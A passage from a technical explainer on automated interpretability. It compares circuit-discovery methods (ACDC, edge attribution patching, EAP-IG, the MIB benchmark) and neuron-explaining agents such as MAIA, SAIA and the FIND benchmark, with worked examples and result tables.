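5. Repeat for the component's other incoming connections, then move to the next component back, until the search reaches the input.

With KL divergence as the metric, the rule in the fourth step is to remove the connection if

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(G \,\|\, H_{\text{new}}) - D_{\mathrm{KL}}(G \,\|\, H) < \tau,$$

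where $G$ is the full model, $H$ is the graph that remains so far, and $H_{\text{new}}$ is the same graph without the connection under test. Suppose $\tau$ is 0.05 and earlier removals have already brought the divergence to 0.10. If one more removal raises it to 0.13, the increase is 0.03 and the connection goes. The next test then starts from 0.13. The threshold limits the damage from each removal but not the total, which can end up many times larger than $\tau$.

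ACDC's earlier results affect its later tests, because a connection it removes stays removed. But its designers fixed the order of the tests and the rule for each outcome, so the program can't write a new prompt or try a different metric after an unexpected result.

On Greater-Than, one run kept 68 connections. All of them belong to the circuit that other researchers had found by hand, and they cover all five types of component in it. Conmy and colleagues coded that circuit with 262 connections, so the run left out about three quarters of it.

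The task about Mary and John, called indirect object identification (IOI), gave a similar result. ACDC took eight minutes on one A100 graphics processor to find nine attention heads, using 50 variations on a single sentence. All nine are in the published circuit of 26 heads, and together they are sufficient for the task. The heads it missed include the negative name movers, which push the model away from the right answer. ACDC found these with a much lower threshold, but the resulting graph had 443 connections and included several heads the earlier study hadn't reported.

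### Two routes to the same answer

ACDC can also miss a component that does exactly the same job as one it keeps. Suppose heads A and B each send a signal of 1 on the original prompt and 0 on the counterfactual, and a later MLP layer outputs 1 if it receives at least one of the two signals. With $a$ and $b$ for the signals, the layer computes

$$y = 1 - \max(0,\; 1 - a - b).$$

On the original prompt, $a = b = 1$ and $y = 1$. Suppose ACDC tests A's connection first. It sets $a$ to 0, and $y$ is still 1 because B's signal is enough. The metric hasn't changed, so ACDC removes the connection. It then sets $b$ to 0 as well, and $y$ drops to 0, so it keeps B's connection. If the search had started with B, it would have kept A's connection instead.

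Conmy and colleagues built a tiny transformer with this structure, and ACDC found only one of the two heads. They call this an existing limitation and expect the toy case to have many easy fixes. The order in which ACDC visits heads also mattered in a trained model. ACDC normally tests the heads in a layer from the highest-numbered to the lowest, but on one task the reverse order gave better results. The numbers are only labels, so a researcher can't tell from them which order is right.

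When two routes, A and B, are equivalent, the search may keep only B. Either route is fine for someone who wants a small network that reproduces the behaviour. But someone who wants to switch the behaviour off might disable B and find that nothing changes, because A still works.

The IOI circuit in GPT-2 Small has this kind of redundancy. Its name mover heads copy the right name to the output, and backup heads take over when researchers disable the name movers. *Slaying the Hydra* (Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues, 2026) reports that patching the main name movers lowers the model's preference for the right name by 0.14, while patching the backups lowers it by 0.74. A ranking by these numbers would put the backups first. The researchers then held later components at their original values during each patch so that these components couldn't compensate. The effect of the main heads rose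 to 1.16, and that of the backups fell to 0.60.

### How the settings change the result

Conmy and colleagues repeated their tests with two metrics and two replacement values, the counterfactual signal and zero. They ran ACDC at many thresholds and compared the results with the known circuits. Each score below is the area under a curve that plots the share of the circuit's connections ACDC kept against the share of other connections it kept by mistake. A perfect search scores 1.

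| Task | KL divergence, counterfactual | Task metric, counterfactual | KL divergence, zeros | Task metric, zeros |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Python documentation | 0.982 | 0.972 | 0.906 | 0.929 |
| Greater-Than | 0.853 | 0.461 | 0.701 | 0.491 |
| IOI | 0.869 | 0.589 | 0.539 | 0.447 |
| Share of "x" in a list (compiled model) | – | 0.679 | – | 1.000 |
| Reversing a list (compiled model) | – | 0.200 | – | 1.000 |

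The last two rows are for transformers that a program called Tracr compiled from a few lines of code, so their circuits are known with certainty. ACDC recovered both circuits exactly when it replaced signals with zeros. With counterfactual signals it did badly on list reversal, even though these had given better results than zeros on IOI. A researcher studying a new behaviour has no published circuit to compare with, so they can't check which setting suits it.

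The run that found 68 correct connections on Greater-Than used the task metric with counterfactual signals, the setting with the lowest score in that row. One good circuit is therefore weak evidence that a setting works well across thresholds.

A search that uses a task metric can discard real parts of a circuit. On IOI, removing a negative name mover raises the right name's logit further above the wrong name's (logits are the raw scores that a model turns into probabilities). This counts as an improvement, so the search discards the negative name mover. Some circuits that Conmy and colleagues found this way had a gap of more than 15 logits between the two names, compared with about 4 in the full model. They recommend KL divergence because it penalises a change in either direction.

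The known circuits aren't perfect standards either. People found them by hand, and Conmy and colleagues expect them to include some unnecessary connections and lack some important ones.

### Estimating every connection at once

ACDC has to run the model once for each connection it tests, which takes a long time in a large model. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, replaced these runs with an estimate. If $M$ is the metric and $e$ is the signal on a connection, the estimated effect of patching that connection is

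$$\Delta M \approx (e_{\text{counterfactual}} - e_{\text{original}})^{\top}\, \frac{\partial M}{\partial e},$$

with the gradient taken on the original prompt. The gradient is the rate at which the metric changes as the signal changes. For example, if the signal goes from 2 to 5 and the gradient is −0.1, the estimate is 3 × (−0.1) = −0.3.

A forward pass runs the model from input to output and gives all the signals for one prompt, so two forward passes cover the original and the counterfactual. One backward pass, the calculation that training uses to work out how each internal number affects the result, gives all the gradients. These three passes are enough for any number of connections, whereas ACDC has to run the model again after each replacement.

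ACDC tests each connection once, so the number of passes it needs grows roughly with the square of the number of components, not exponentially as Syed and colleagues write. For GPT-2 Small, this means about 32,000 passes, compared with three for edge attribution patching.

Edge attribution patching (EAP) ranks all connections by the size of their estimated patching effects and keeps the top ones. It matched the known circuits better than ACDC on two of three tasks, while ACDC with KL divergence did better on the third. This is surprising because the estimates were poor. On the Python task, they explained only 27% of the variation in the true patching effects and were on average about twice as large. The ranking can still be useful despite such errors if the important connections have clearly larger estimates than the rest. On IOI, only six connections outside the known circuit had an estimate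 beyond ±0.25.

Syed and colleagues also ran ACDC on the connections that EAP had kept, and the combination did better on the Python task than EAP alone. EAP's fast estimate removes most of the graph, so the slower ACDC only has to test the remaining connections.

### Flat gradients

The estimate fails on both head A and head B. On the original prompt, their signals add up to 2, but the layer's output stops rising once their sum reaches 1. A slight change in either signal therefore doesn't change the output, so both gradients are zero and EAP drops both connections, while ACDC keeps one of them.

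Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, fix this with integrated gradients, an older technique for working out which words in the input matter. Their variant, EAP-IG, measures the gradient at several points between the two prompts and takes the average:

$$\Delta M \approx (e_{\text{counterfactual}} - e_{\text{original}})^{\top}\, \frac{1}{m} \sum_{k=1}^{m} \left.\frac{\partial M}{\partial e}\right|_{x' + \frac{k}{m}(x - x')} .$$

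Here $x$ and $x'$ are the original and counterfactual prompts, converted to the numbers the model takes as input, so the program can blend them. Hanna and colleagues use $m = 5$ points.

If both signals in the example rise steadily along this path, each signal is 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1 at the five points. The layer's output rises until the signals add up to 1, so the gradient is 1 at the first two points and 0 at the other three. The average is 0.4, and each connection gets an estimate of −0.4. Both connections now rank well above the irrelevant ones. With more points, the two estimates would approach −0.5 each, which adds up to the true effect of removing both.

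The method needs a gradient at each of the five points, so it takes more compute than EAP, but the number of passes still doesn't depend on the number of connections. The method also makes KL divergence usable. On the original prompt, the unpatched model's divergence from itself is zero, the lowest possible value, so the gradient there is zero for every connection.

Hanna and colleagues measured a circuit's faithfulness by replacing the signals on all connections outside it and checking how much of the model's performance remained, from 0 for none to 1 for all. On six tasks in GPT-2 Small, EAP-IG's circuits were at least as faithful as EAP's. The gap was large for subject-verb agreement, where the model has to follow "The keys on the cabinet" with "are". EAP's circuits recovered none of this behaviour until they had 1,000 connections. Unlike EAP, the other methods gave a high rank to the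 connection from the input to the first MLP layer, which the task depends on.

EAP-IG wasn't always the best method. On IOI, with logit difference as the metric, the circuits from both gradient methods levelled off at a faithfulness of about 0.6, while circuits from exact patching soon passed 0.8. Hanna and colleagues also warn against judging a circuit by how many components it shares with a known one. Their circuits for naming a capital's country and naming a word's category had similar components, with an overlap of 0.58, but the category circuit reached a faithfulness of 0.61 on the capitals task, while the capitals circuit reached only 0.2 on the category task.

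### Scores on a shared benchmark

These studies used different prompts and measures, so their results are hard to compare. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) therefore introduced the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, with fixed counterfactuals and a hidden test set. Its circuit track has four tasks: IOI, arithmetic, simple multiple-choice questions, and school science questions from the ARC dataset.

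Each method ranks the connections, and the benchmark builds circuits from the top 0.1%, 0.2%, 0.5% and so on up to all of them. With $f(k)$ for the faithfulness of the circuit that contains a share $k$ of the connections, the two scores are

$$\text{CPR} = \int_0^1 f(k)\,dk, \qquad \text{CMD} = \int_0^1 |1 - f(k)|\,dk .$$

The first, the circuit performance ratio, rewards circuits that do the task well, even if they do it better than the full model. The second, the circuit-model distance, counts any difference from the full model as an error, so 0 is best. Some of the distances were:

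| Method | IOI, GPT-2 Small | IOI, Qwen-2.5 0.5B | IOI, Llama-3.1 8B | ARC Challenge, Llama-3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random ranking | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Exact patching of each connection | 0.02 | 0.49 | – | – |
| EAP | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.01 | 0.18 |
| EAP with average signals | 0.29 | 0.18 | 0.04 | 0.20 |
| EAP-IG | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.22 |
| Learned mask | 0.03 | 0.03 | – | – |

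The learned mask comes from a method that trains a number for each connection to determine whether it stays in the circuit. EAP-IG had the best average on both scores, but EAP did slightly better on the science questions in the table. ACDC wasn't among the methods compared.

EAP approximates exact patching, yet exact patching did far worse than EAP on Qwen. Mueller and colleagues ran exact patching on fewer examples because it is so slow, which may explain part of the gap. It also tests each connection with all the others intact, so it can misjudge the effect of removing many at once.

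In the row for average signals, EAP used a component's average output instead of its counterfactual one, and the distance on GPT-2 Small rose from 0.03 to 0.29. This comparison favours counterfactuals, though, because the benchmark also uses them to test the finished circuits.

Low distances on this benchmark don't guarantee that a method finds good small circuits. Both scores give equal weight to equal ranges of $k$, so 80% of the weight falls on circuits with more than a fifth of the model's connections. Exact patching was clearly ahead on IOI when Hanna and colleagues looked at circuits of at most 2,000 connections, about 6% of GPT-2 Small, but the same methods get almost the same scores on the benchmark.

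*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports on a competition in which three teams entered eight methods, which were evaluated on the benchmark's hidden test set. One team averaged the scores of several methods and reached a performance ratio of 2.43 on IOI in GPT-2 Small, compared with 1.85 for EAP-IG. A ratio above 1 means that the circuits on average preferred the right name more strongly than the full model does, so the increase shows better performance but not closer resemblance to the model. Another team noticed that some connections helped on certain prompts and hurt on others. Among other changes, it recalculated the scores on many resamples of the data and dropped connections whose scores kept changing sign. Its distances were mostly no higher than EAP-IG's, but on multiple-choice questions in Llama the distance was 0.45, compared with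 0.14 for EAP-IG.

No method from 2026 is a clear winner either. *Circuit Fingerprints* (2026) reports scores comparable to those of EAP and EAP-IG on three tasks. *IBCircuit* (2026) introduces a method that recovered the published IOI circuit better than the older algorithms but did worse than ACDC on Greater-Than. *CircuitKIT* (2026), a software package that offers many of these algorithms, still recommends EAP-IG as the default.

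Vaidyanathan and colleagues tried to deal with redundancy. Their method, JuntaLearner, patches whole sets of heads at once and gradually learns which heads belong in the most damaging sets. The sets start large, so a main head and its backup can fall into the same set, and then shrink to separate the members. On the benchmark's public test data, JuntaLearner's circuits had lower distances than those of MAttr, another 2026 method. Patching JuntaLearner's circuits also did more damage to the target task, both before and after subtracting the damage to other tasks. Vaidyanathan and colleagues devised these two damage measures themselves, while the distance measure comes from the benchmark.

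### Many circuits for one behaviour

A search can return different circuits for the same behaviour even when the metric and type of replacement stay the same. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) ran ACDC on a simple copying task in which the model reads A B C D, later sees A B C again, and has to continue with D. In each of five models of different sizes, they varied only how common the tokens were, using four frequency bands and a mixed control. Three runs for each combination of model and token condition gave 75 circuits.

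The circuits for rare tokens were larger than those for common ones and contained different connections, but this does not show that the models copy rare words by a different mechanism. When the researchers tested each circuit on the other bands, connections that ACDC had found for only one band helped on the others too. In all but the smallest model, a core that most bands shared was enough for at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Repeated runs within one band also gave different graphs that did the same job.

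Bayat Makou and colleagues checked whether the tests were too weak to detect a real difference. They trained small transformers to follow one of two rules depending on a cue, and confirmed that each rule used its own components. Their method detected that difference. They suggest that ACDC often has to choose between connections that can substitute for each other, and that small differences in the prompts are enough to change the choice.

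They recommend running the search several times and keeping the connections that appear in most runs. This removes some accidental choices, but if every run tested A first, the search would still miss the same head in the example with A and B.

The scores also depend on how an evaluator rebuilds the circuit. Many studies keep all outgoing connections of every component in the circuit, including those the search removed. In Bayat Makou and colleagues' tests, this raised accuracy by up to 85 percentage points compared with keeping only the selected connections.

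### A graph without descriptions

Even a successful search outputs only a set of components and connections, sometimes with a number for the strength of each. Conmy and colleagues describe a study of how GPT-2 Small completes "So Dave is a really great friend, isn't" with "he". ACDC returned a path from the name, through two attention heads in the middle of the model and an MLP layer at the word "is", to two late heads that affect the output. The graph contained no statement that the path carries information about gender.

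The researchers came up with that interpretation because they knew what the prompts had in common. They then found that, in ordinary runs of the model, the middle heads read from the name and the late heads read from "is". This fits the idea that the model gathers the information at "is" before using it. They also patched parts of the path again to check that the path mattered.

Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026) say in *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* that this later work is still largely manual. They have built agents for it, as have Haklay and colleagues.

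## How does an open-ended agent such as MAIA investigate a neuron?

To investigate a single neuron in an image model, MAIA (the Multimodal Automated Interpretability Agent) proposes a role for the neuron, tests the proposal and changes it when a test fails. Interpreting a circuit graph follows the same cycle. Rott Shaham, Schwettmann and colleagues built MAIA on GPT-4V, an early OpenAI model that could read images as well as text (*A Multimodal Automated Interpretability Agent*, 2024). GPT-4V and MAIA's image generator, Stable Diffusion v1.5, are now far behind current models, but later vision agents have kept MAIA's design.

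### Access to the neuron

An investigation begins with a query in plain English, such as "describe the behavior of unit 487 in layer 4 of CLIP". The backbone also receives documentation for two Python classes, whose functions it can call in the programs it writes.

The System class connects the backbone to the subject model. It takes a list of images and returns, for each one, the neuron's highest activation and a copy of the image darkened outside the most active region. It has no function for changing the neuron's activation, so MAIA's labels, like those from the OpenAI pipeline, describe only what activates a neuron.

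The Tools class contains the rest:

| Tool | What it provides |
|---|---|
| Exemplars | The 15 images from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, that activate the neuron most |
| Image generation | New images from prompts that the backbone writes |
| Image editing | Pairs of images, before and after a change such as "replace the dog with a lion" |
| Description and summary | A text in which a fresh instance of GPT-4V describes the active regions or what they have in common |
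| Log | A record of the results that the backbone chose to keep |

The fresh instance has no access to the current hypotheses. If the backbone is testing whether a neuron responds to bow ties, it may describe a blurred patch of fabric as a bow tie, while the fresh instance is more likely to describe it as fabric. The backbone also chooses which results to log, and later experiments can use only those results.

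### Writing and running an experiment

In each round, the backbone writes a short Python program, and the system runs it and returns the activations and images. The backbone then updates a list of hypotheses and writes the next program. One example program in the documentation generates three images of a dog standing on grass and edits them so that the dog sits, runs or eats. If the neuron is equally active on all the images, the dog's posture probably doesn't affect the neuron's activity.

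The prompt requires each round to contain one program, a list of hypotheses, and a log entry at the end. It also tells the backbone to continue until it has proved or disproved every hypothesis, and then give a description and a short label. If the neuron responds to several unrelated things, the label should list them all. Within this format, the backbone makes all four decisions that define an open agent.

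Rott Shaham and colleagues' work on a dog classifier shows a whole investigation. The subject model was a ResNet-18, a small image network, trained on synthetic pictures of Labradors, corgis, bulldogs and dachshunds. In the training pictures, each breed tended to appear against its own type of background, such as snow or jungle. A neuron that seems to detect a breed might therefore be detecting the background. The query asked MAIA to classify each neuron as "selective" for one breed or "spurious". A typical investigation of a neuron whose exemplars share a background went like this:

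1. The backbone requests the exemplars and finds the same background in all of them. It was free to begin with a different tool, although it often starts with this one.
2. The exemplars can't show whether the breed or the background activates the neuron. The backbone chooses new inputs to find out, often all four breeds in several environments.
3. It reads the activations. If the neuron also responds to other breeds, or responds to its usual breed only in one setting, the "selective" hypothesis fails. The backbone can accept this result, repeat the test or try a different one.
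4. It decides that it has enough evidence and returns the label with its reasons.

MIT CSAIL's project web page, *A Multimodal Automated Interpretability Agent* (2024), shows one neuron that MAIA classified as spurious after such an investigation and another that it classified as selective.

Testing every breed in several settings separates two explanations that the exemplars do not distinguish, as the sentence about the flooded ferry yard did for "bank". But the backbone's prompt listed the five environments in the training data and defined a neuron as spurious if it depended on anything other than the dog. This nearly specified what to test, although the prompt didn't include which breed went with which background. The runs are therefore good evidence that GPT-4V could turn a hint into a controlled experiment, but weaker evidence that it would have thought of the experiment unaided.

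### MAIA compared with a captioner and human experts

Rott Shaham and colleagues compared MAIA with MILAN, a fixed pipeline from 2022. MIT CSAIL's *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features* explains how MILAN works. It takes the image regions that activate a neuron most and captions them with a model trained on people's descriptions of such regions. For a set of regions $E$, it looks for the description $d$ with the highest pointwise mutual information,

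$$\log p(d \mid E) - \log p(d),$$

which favours descriptions that fit these regions much better than they fit regions in general. Suppose "animals" has a probability of 0.20 for one neuron's regions and 0.10 overall, while "birds on poles" has 0.05 and 0.001. With natural logarithms, "animals" scores 0.7 and "birds on poles" scores 3.9, so MILAN prefers the specific phrase even though it is less probable. It never tests the phrase on a new image.

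The comparison covered 100 neurons in each of three vision models: ResNet-152, an image classifier; DINO, a transformer trained without labels; and the image half of CLIP, which learned to match pictures with captions. Eight interpretability researchers also labelled a quarter of the neurons, using MAIA's tools and instructions. They needed a median of seven interactions per neuron, and up to 39 for difficult ones.

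To score the labels, GPT-4 wrote seven image prompts for each label that should activate the neuron if the label was right, and seven that should not, giving 42 prompts for a neuron with all three labels. A second instance of GPT-4 then picked the seven prompts from this pool that fitted each label best and the seven that fitted it least. The researchers generated the images and measured the neuron's activations. The average activations on the best-fitting images are given below and are comparable only within a row, since each model has its own scale.

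| Subject model | MILAN | MAIA | Human experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152 | 2.99 | 3.50 | 4.15 |
| DINO | 1.03 | 1.93 | 1.97 |
| CLIP | 2.79 | 3.41 | 3.29 |

MAIA beat MILAN on all three models. On ResNet-152, nearly all of its lead came from the last block of layers, where it averaged 7.10 and MILAN averaged 5.41. In the earlier layers the two were never more than 0.05 apart, so MAIA's experiments made little difference there. Experts found more in the second-to-last block, where their labels averaged 2.59, about twice the average of either automated method, though on only a handful of neurons.

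The table probably understates the gap between MAIA and the experts on DINO. The table's averages for MAIA and MILAN match the average of the paper's layer results, weighted by the number of units in each layer. The same calculation for the experts gives about 2.75, not the table's 1.97.

This test also gives high scores to labels that are too narrow. If a neuron responds to trains and to musical instruments, the seven best prompts for the label "trains" will all show trains and activate the neuron strongly, so the label gets a high average even though it leaves out musical instruments.

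To test MAIA against known answers, Rott Shaham and colleagues built 85 synthetic neurons, using an approach from their earlier benchmark, FIND. Each neuron is a program that uses existing detection and segmentation models to look for a given concept in an image, and returns its confidence as the activation. About half respond to a single concept, such as stripes. Others respond to either of two concepts, or to one concept only if another is present, such as a dog with a leash.

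Human judges saw the true concept and two labels, and chose the label that matched it better. They preferred MAIA's label to MILAN's in 73% of trials, an expert's to MILAN's in 83%, and MAIA's to an expert's in 53%. The paper gives a margin of error of 0.1 percentage points for the last figure, which seems far too small. The experts had labelled a quarter of the neurons, about 21, and ten judges compared each pair of labels. With about 210 judgements, the margin should be about seven points, so the result is consistent with a tie.

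Synthetic neurons are also easier to investigate than many real ones, because they can only respond to concepts that the detection model recognises. A neuron that responds to edges, or to the spoke pattern that a flower shares with a bicycle wheel, has no synthetic counterpart.

### Which tools mattered

MAIA's lead over MILAN doesn't isolate the benefit of choosing experiments, because MAIA also used a much stronger model to look at the images. Rott Shaham and colleagues came closer to isolating it by removing tools while keeping GPT-4V. On neurons that experts had labelled, MAIA did worse with only exemplars or only generated images than with its full toolset. It did best when it started with real photographs and then tested its ideas on generated images.

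The sizes of these effects are less clear. The appendix reports average activations for exemplars alone, for Stable Diffusion and for DALL-E 3, a stronger image generator, but has no column for the full system:

| Subject model | Exemplars alone | Stable Diffusion v1.5 | DALL-E 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152 | 3.53 | 3.56 | 4.64 |
| DINO | 1.48 | 1.98 | 1.88 |
| CLIP | 2.34 | 3.62 | 4.34 |

On ResNet-152, exemplars alone did about as well as Stable Diffusion's images, but on CLIP they did much worse. DALL-E 3 clearly improved results on two models and slightly worsened them on DINO. Rott Shaham and colleagues suggest that the quality of MAIA's tools may have limited it more than its ability to use them. Replacing an agent's image generator can therefore improve its results, even if the backbone model reasons no better.

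### Repairing a classifier

The researchers used MAIA's judgments of the dog neurons to choose units for a new classifier. They first trained a simple classifier on the 512 units in the original classifier's last layer, with an ℓ1 penalty that pushed most of the weights to zero, and kept the 50 units whose weights remained. MAIA investigated each of the 50 and judged 22 to be selective. A new classifier trained on those 22 units, with the same skewed data, was much more accurate on test pictures in which the pairings of breeds and backgrounds had changed.

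| Units used | Number of units | Balanced data needed? | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 512 | No | 0.731 |
| Chosen by ℓ1 penalty | 50 | No | 0.779 |
| Random selection from those 50 | 22 | No | 0.705 |
| Chosen by ℓ1 penalty | 22 | No | 0.757 |
| Chosen by MAIA | 22 | No | 0.837 |
| Chosen by ℓ1 penalty, tuned for accuracy | 147 | Yes | 0.830 |
| Chosen by ℓ1 penalty | 22 | Yes | 0.865 |

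Almost half of the improvement from 0.731 to 0.837 came when the penalty reduced the 512 units to 50, before MAIA did anything. The rest came from MAIA's choice of units rather than from using fewer of them, since random sets of 22 did worse than the full 50. The random sets are also the fairest comparison, because the researchers trained classifiers on them the same way as on MAIA's units, without the penalty.

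The last two rows use a small balanced set of 320 pictures, in which breed and background are unrelated. With this data, the ordinary statistical method beats MAIA without an agent, using the same number of units as MAIA. MAIA is most useful when balanced data is unavailable, which is common because collecting it requires knowing which correlation to remove.

Rott Shaham and colleagues also used MAIA to study a classifier's final outputs. They named a class and asked MAIA to find settings in which the classifier gives that class a low score even though the object is present. For some classes, such as flagpoles, MAIA found no such settings. For others, it found only broad categories of failure. The researchers warn that finding no bias doesn't prove a model has none, because MAIA may not have tried an image that would reveal it.

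### How MAIA goes wrong

Some failures come from the tools. Stable Diffusion often gave an attribute to the wrong object, and the editing model failed at unusual changes, such as replacing a person with a vase. The backbone can then design a good experiment but draw the wrong conclusion because the neuron never received the intended image. As a workaround, the documentation tells the backbone to ask for replacements ("replace the bowtie with a plain shirt") and never for removals.

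Other failures come from the backbone's decisions. In one published run, MAIA generated an underwater scene that activated the neuron more strongly than any exemplar had. It then wrote a label that fitted this one image, without checking whether the neuron responded to something more general. Rott Shaham and colleagues call this confirmation bias and report that MAIA also draws conclusions from small samples. They say MAIA needs human supervision to catch such mistakes.

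The prompt may have encouraged this behaviour. It includes an instruction for the backbone to update its hypotheses only when activations are higher than in earlier experiments. Under that rule, an image that unexpectedly fails to activate the neuron is no reason to change the explanation, though such failures are often more useful than high activations. If a neuron labelled "underwater scenes" doesn't respond to five other underwater scenes, the label is wrong, however strongly the neuron responded to the original image.

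### A check before stopping

*Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (Li, Lopez Camuñas et al., 2025) describes SAIA, a later agent that looks for visual attributes that a whole model relies on, such as the presence of flowers in the case of a vase detector. SAIA investigates much as MAIA does, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the backbone and a newer image generator, but it has to pass a test before it can finish, so the backbone no longer decides alone when to stop.

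In one example, SAIA concluded that a model recognised teddy bears by their "educational settings". A separate instance of Claude then wrote prompts for images of teddy bears in educational settings, which should score high, and images of teddy bears elsewhere, which should score low. The highest-scoring images showed children interacting directly with the bear, whatever the setting. The system returned these results to SAIA, which changed its explanation to "child interaction" and began another round of experiments.

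SAIA stops when the average scores of the two sets are far enough apart, or after ten rounds. Most runs take two to four rounds. The backbone still chooses its experiments and how to respond to a failed check, but the designers set the check and the threshold, so SAIA is an open-ended agent inside a loop of fixed stages.

The researchers tested SAIA on 130 artificial models with known dependencies. Each model combines an object detector with a second detector that lowers the score if some attribute is missing, such as a beach behind a bird. The main measure was how often an explanation correctly predicted whether an image would score high or low. SAIA's results improved over successive rounds and ended better than those of a MAIA-style agent with the same tools and backbone. They also beat the best of ten independent runs of that agent, so repeated attempts alone don't explain the improvement.

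This measure is nearly the same as SAIA's own stopping test, which gives SAIA an advantage. Its lead was smaller when explanations were compared with the true dependencies, which is a more independent test. For models with a strong dependency, GPT-4 judged SAIA's explanation closer to the truth than a competitor's in 59% to 62% of comparisons, where 50% would be a tie.

Another ten models each depended on two attributes. When a model required both, such as a bench being wooden and on a beach, SAIA found both in four out of five cases. When either attribute was enough, it found both in only one out of five. The MAIA-style agent never found both. The either-or case is hard because an explanation that names only one attribute can still pass the check. Li, Lopez Camuñas and colleagues suggest designing experiments that force the agent to keep looking after its first success.

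SAIA also examined two widely used models and reported that CLIP relies on classroom backgrounds to recognise teachers, and that YOLOv8, an object detector, relies on crosswalks to detect pedestrians. SAIA did less well on artificial models with unusual dependencies, such as an apron detector that responds only when a man wears the apron. The researchers think the backbone's expectations about the world may limit which hypotheses it proposes.

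### MAIA on open models

MAIA depended on a commercial backbone model, which brought costs and rate limits. Camuñas and colleagues released OpenMAIA, an open-source version, in 2025. In *AnyBottle* (2026), Stammer, Rao and colleagues used OpenMAIA with Qwen3-VL-8B, an open model small enough to run on their own hardware, and with open models for generating and editing images. After 25 rounds without an answer, the system prompts the backbone for its conclusion.

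AnyBottle is a method for building image classifiers whose predictions depend on a small set of nameable features. It first selects the useful features from the 8,192 in a sparse autoencoder, and OpenMAIA then names them. It kept 34 features on one simple dataset and 447 on a dataset of skin lesions. Stammer and colleagues consider a MAIA-style agent too expensive for thousands of features but affordable for a few dozen.

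The smaller backbone needed a different prompt. The exemplar images didn't fit into its context window, the amount of material it can process at once, so another call to the model summarised the top four in words. If this summary seemed decisive, the backbone could answer immediately, and the agent then worked much like a captioner, without running any experiments. Otherwise, the prompt listed properties for it to tell apart: shape, texture, colour, part or whole object, and background. The prompt also included repeated warnings that the dogs and cats in the documentation's examples were not evidence about the feature, which suggests the model had been copying them into its labels.

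These instructions didn't prevent every mistake. OpenMAIA named one feature "gas-station fuel nozzle / car fuel-filler inlet", although several of its top-activating images probably showed chainsaw handles. The feature seems to respond to mechanical parts with a grip, and the label is too specific. The agent could have tested this directly by using its image editor to replace a fuel nozzle with another gripped tool.

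## When does choosing the next input beat a fixed set of examples?

MAIA could look at exemplars and make its own images, and it did best when it used both. To measure what each contributes, researchers need units whose correct explanation they already know. Schwettmann, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2023) built 2,275 such units for *FIND*. They gave the same language models three ways to investigate them: a fixed set of examples, a free choice of inputs, or the examples followed by a free choice.

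### Functions with known answers

Each unit in FIND is a short program that the explainer can run on any input but can't read. A thousand of the programs take a number, and another thousand change a string, for example by reversing it. The remaining 275 imitate parts of a language model, and only these were tested in all three conditions.

Of the 275, 200 are concept detectors, each with a hidden concept such as road transport or lighthouses. Vicuna-13B, a small language model, receives a word and an instruction to answer 1 if the word relates to the concept and 0 if it doesn't. The function then returns

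$$s = \frac{p_1}{p_0 + p_1},$$

where $p_1$ and $p_0$ are the probabilities that Vicuna gives to the two answers. For road transport, "car" returns 0.98 and "boat" returns 0.0004. Sixty of the detectors respond to either of two concepts, as a polysemantic neuron might.

The other 75 functions apply a factual relation. For example, one turns a country into its capital and returns "undefined" for words that aren't countries. Two thirds of these functions also have an exception, such as returning "undefined" for every country in South America.

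A separate model scores each description by using it to pick the matching item out of three, one from the target function and two from other functions. The items are single words for a concept detector and pairs such as "Germany, Berlin" for a relation. The model does this ten times per function, and guessing would be right about 33% of the time. Given the true descriptions, it picked the right item 98% of the time for concepts and almost always for relations.

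### Three ways to investigate

The success rates were:

| Backbone | Concepts, examples only | Concepts, free choice | Concepts, both | Relations, examples only | Relations, free choice | Relations, both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.89 | 0.56 | 0.89 | 0.74 | 0.78 | 0.92 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.81 | 0.39 | 0.88 | 0.64 | 0.37 | 0.68 |
| Llama-2 70B | 0.61 | 0.34 | 0.62 | 0.44 | 0.47 | 0.46 |
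| Llama-2 13B | 0.54 | 0.34 | 0.58 | 0.45 | 0.46 | 0.42 |

In Schwettmann and colleagues' results for concepts, all four models did worse when they had to choose every input themselves than when they were given examples. This doesn't fit the claim in their introduction that the best agent outperformed non-interactive methods. On relations, GPT-4 did slightly better with free choice than with examples, but the gap of 0.04 is equivalent to three functions out of 75. GPT-3.5 did much worse with free choice.

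The Llama results provide little evidence about whether choosing the next input helps, because both models often made up outputs without running the function. They averaged 1.4 rounds of queries per function, compared with 4.1 for GPT-4.

The examples were also unusually helpful. For each function, the researchers took two related inputs and eight unrelated ones from lists that people had written for the benchmark. Nobody can write such a list for a real neuron, because the neuron's concept is what the explainer is trying to find. A pipeline has to search a corpus for exemplars instead. The search can fail if the corpus contains little of what the neuron responds to, but a successful one usually returns more than two examples that activate the neuron.

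GPT-4's tie at 0.89 on concepts may come partly from the scoring. Suppose the concept is road transport and GPT-4 describes it as "transport" after seeing the examples. Further queries about boats and aircraft could correct this. But if the evaluator has to choose between "truck", "humidity" and "sonnet", either description would lead it to "truck", so the more precise one scores no higher. The test would need more items like "boat" to detect the improvement from experiments that narrow a description.

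### Finding a drop and finding an interval

The number of possible inputs to search may explain why choosing its own inputs hurt GPT-4 so much more on concepts than on relations. FIND's numeric functions are the simplest example. They accept inputs from −128 to 128, a range with 257 whole numbers.

Suppose a function returns 10 on the left of this range and 0 on the right, and the explainer has to find where it drops. A full sweep takes 257 queries. A fixed list can't be much shorter, because if it leaves out 37, for example, a drop just before 37 looks the same as a drop just after it. Bisection takes only 8 queries. It queries the middle of the range to find which half contains the drop, then does the same within that half, and so on. The drop can lie in any of the 256 gaps between neighbouring numbers, and each query halves the number of possible gaps, so 8 queries leave only one ($2^8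 = 256$).

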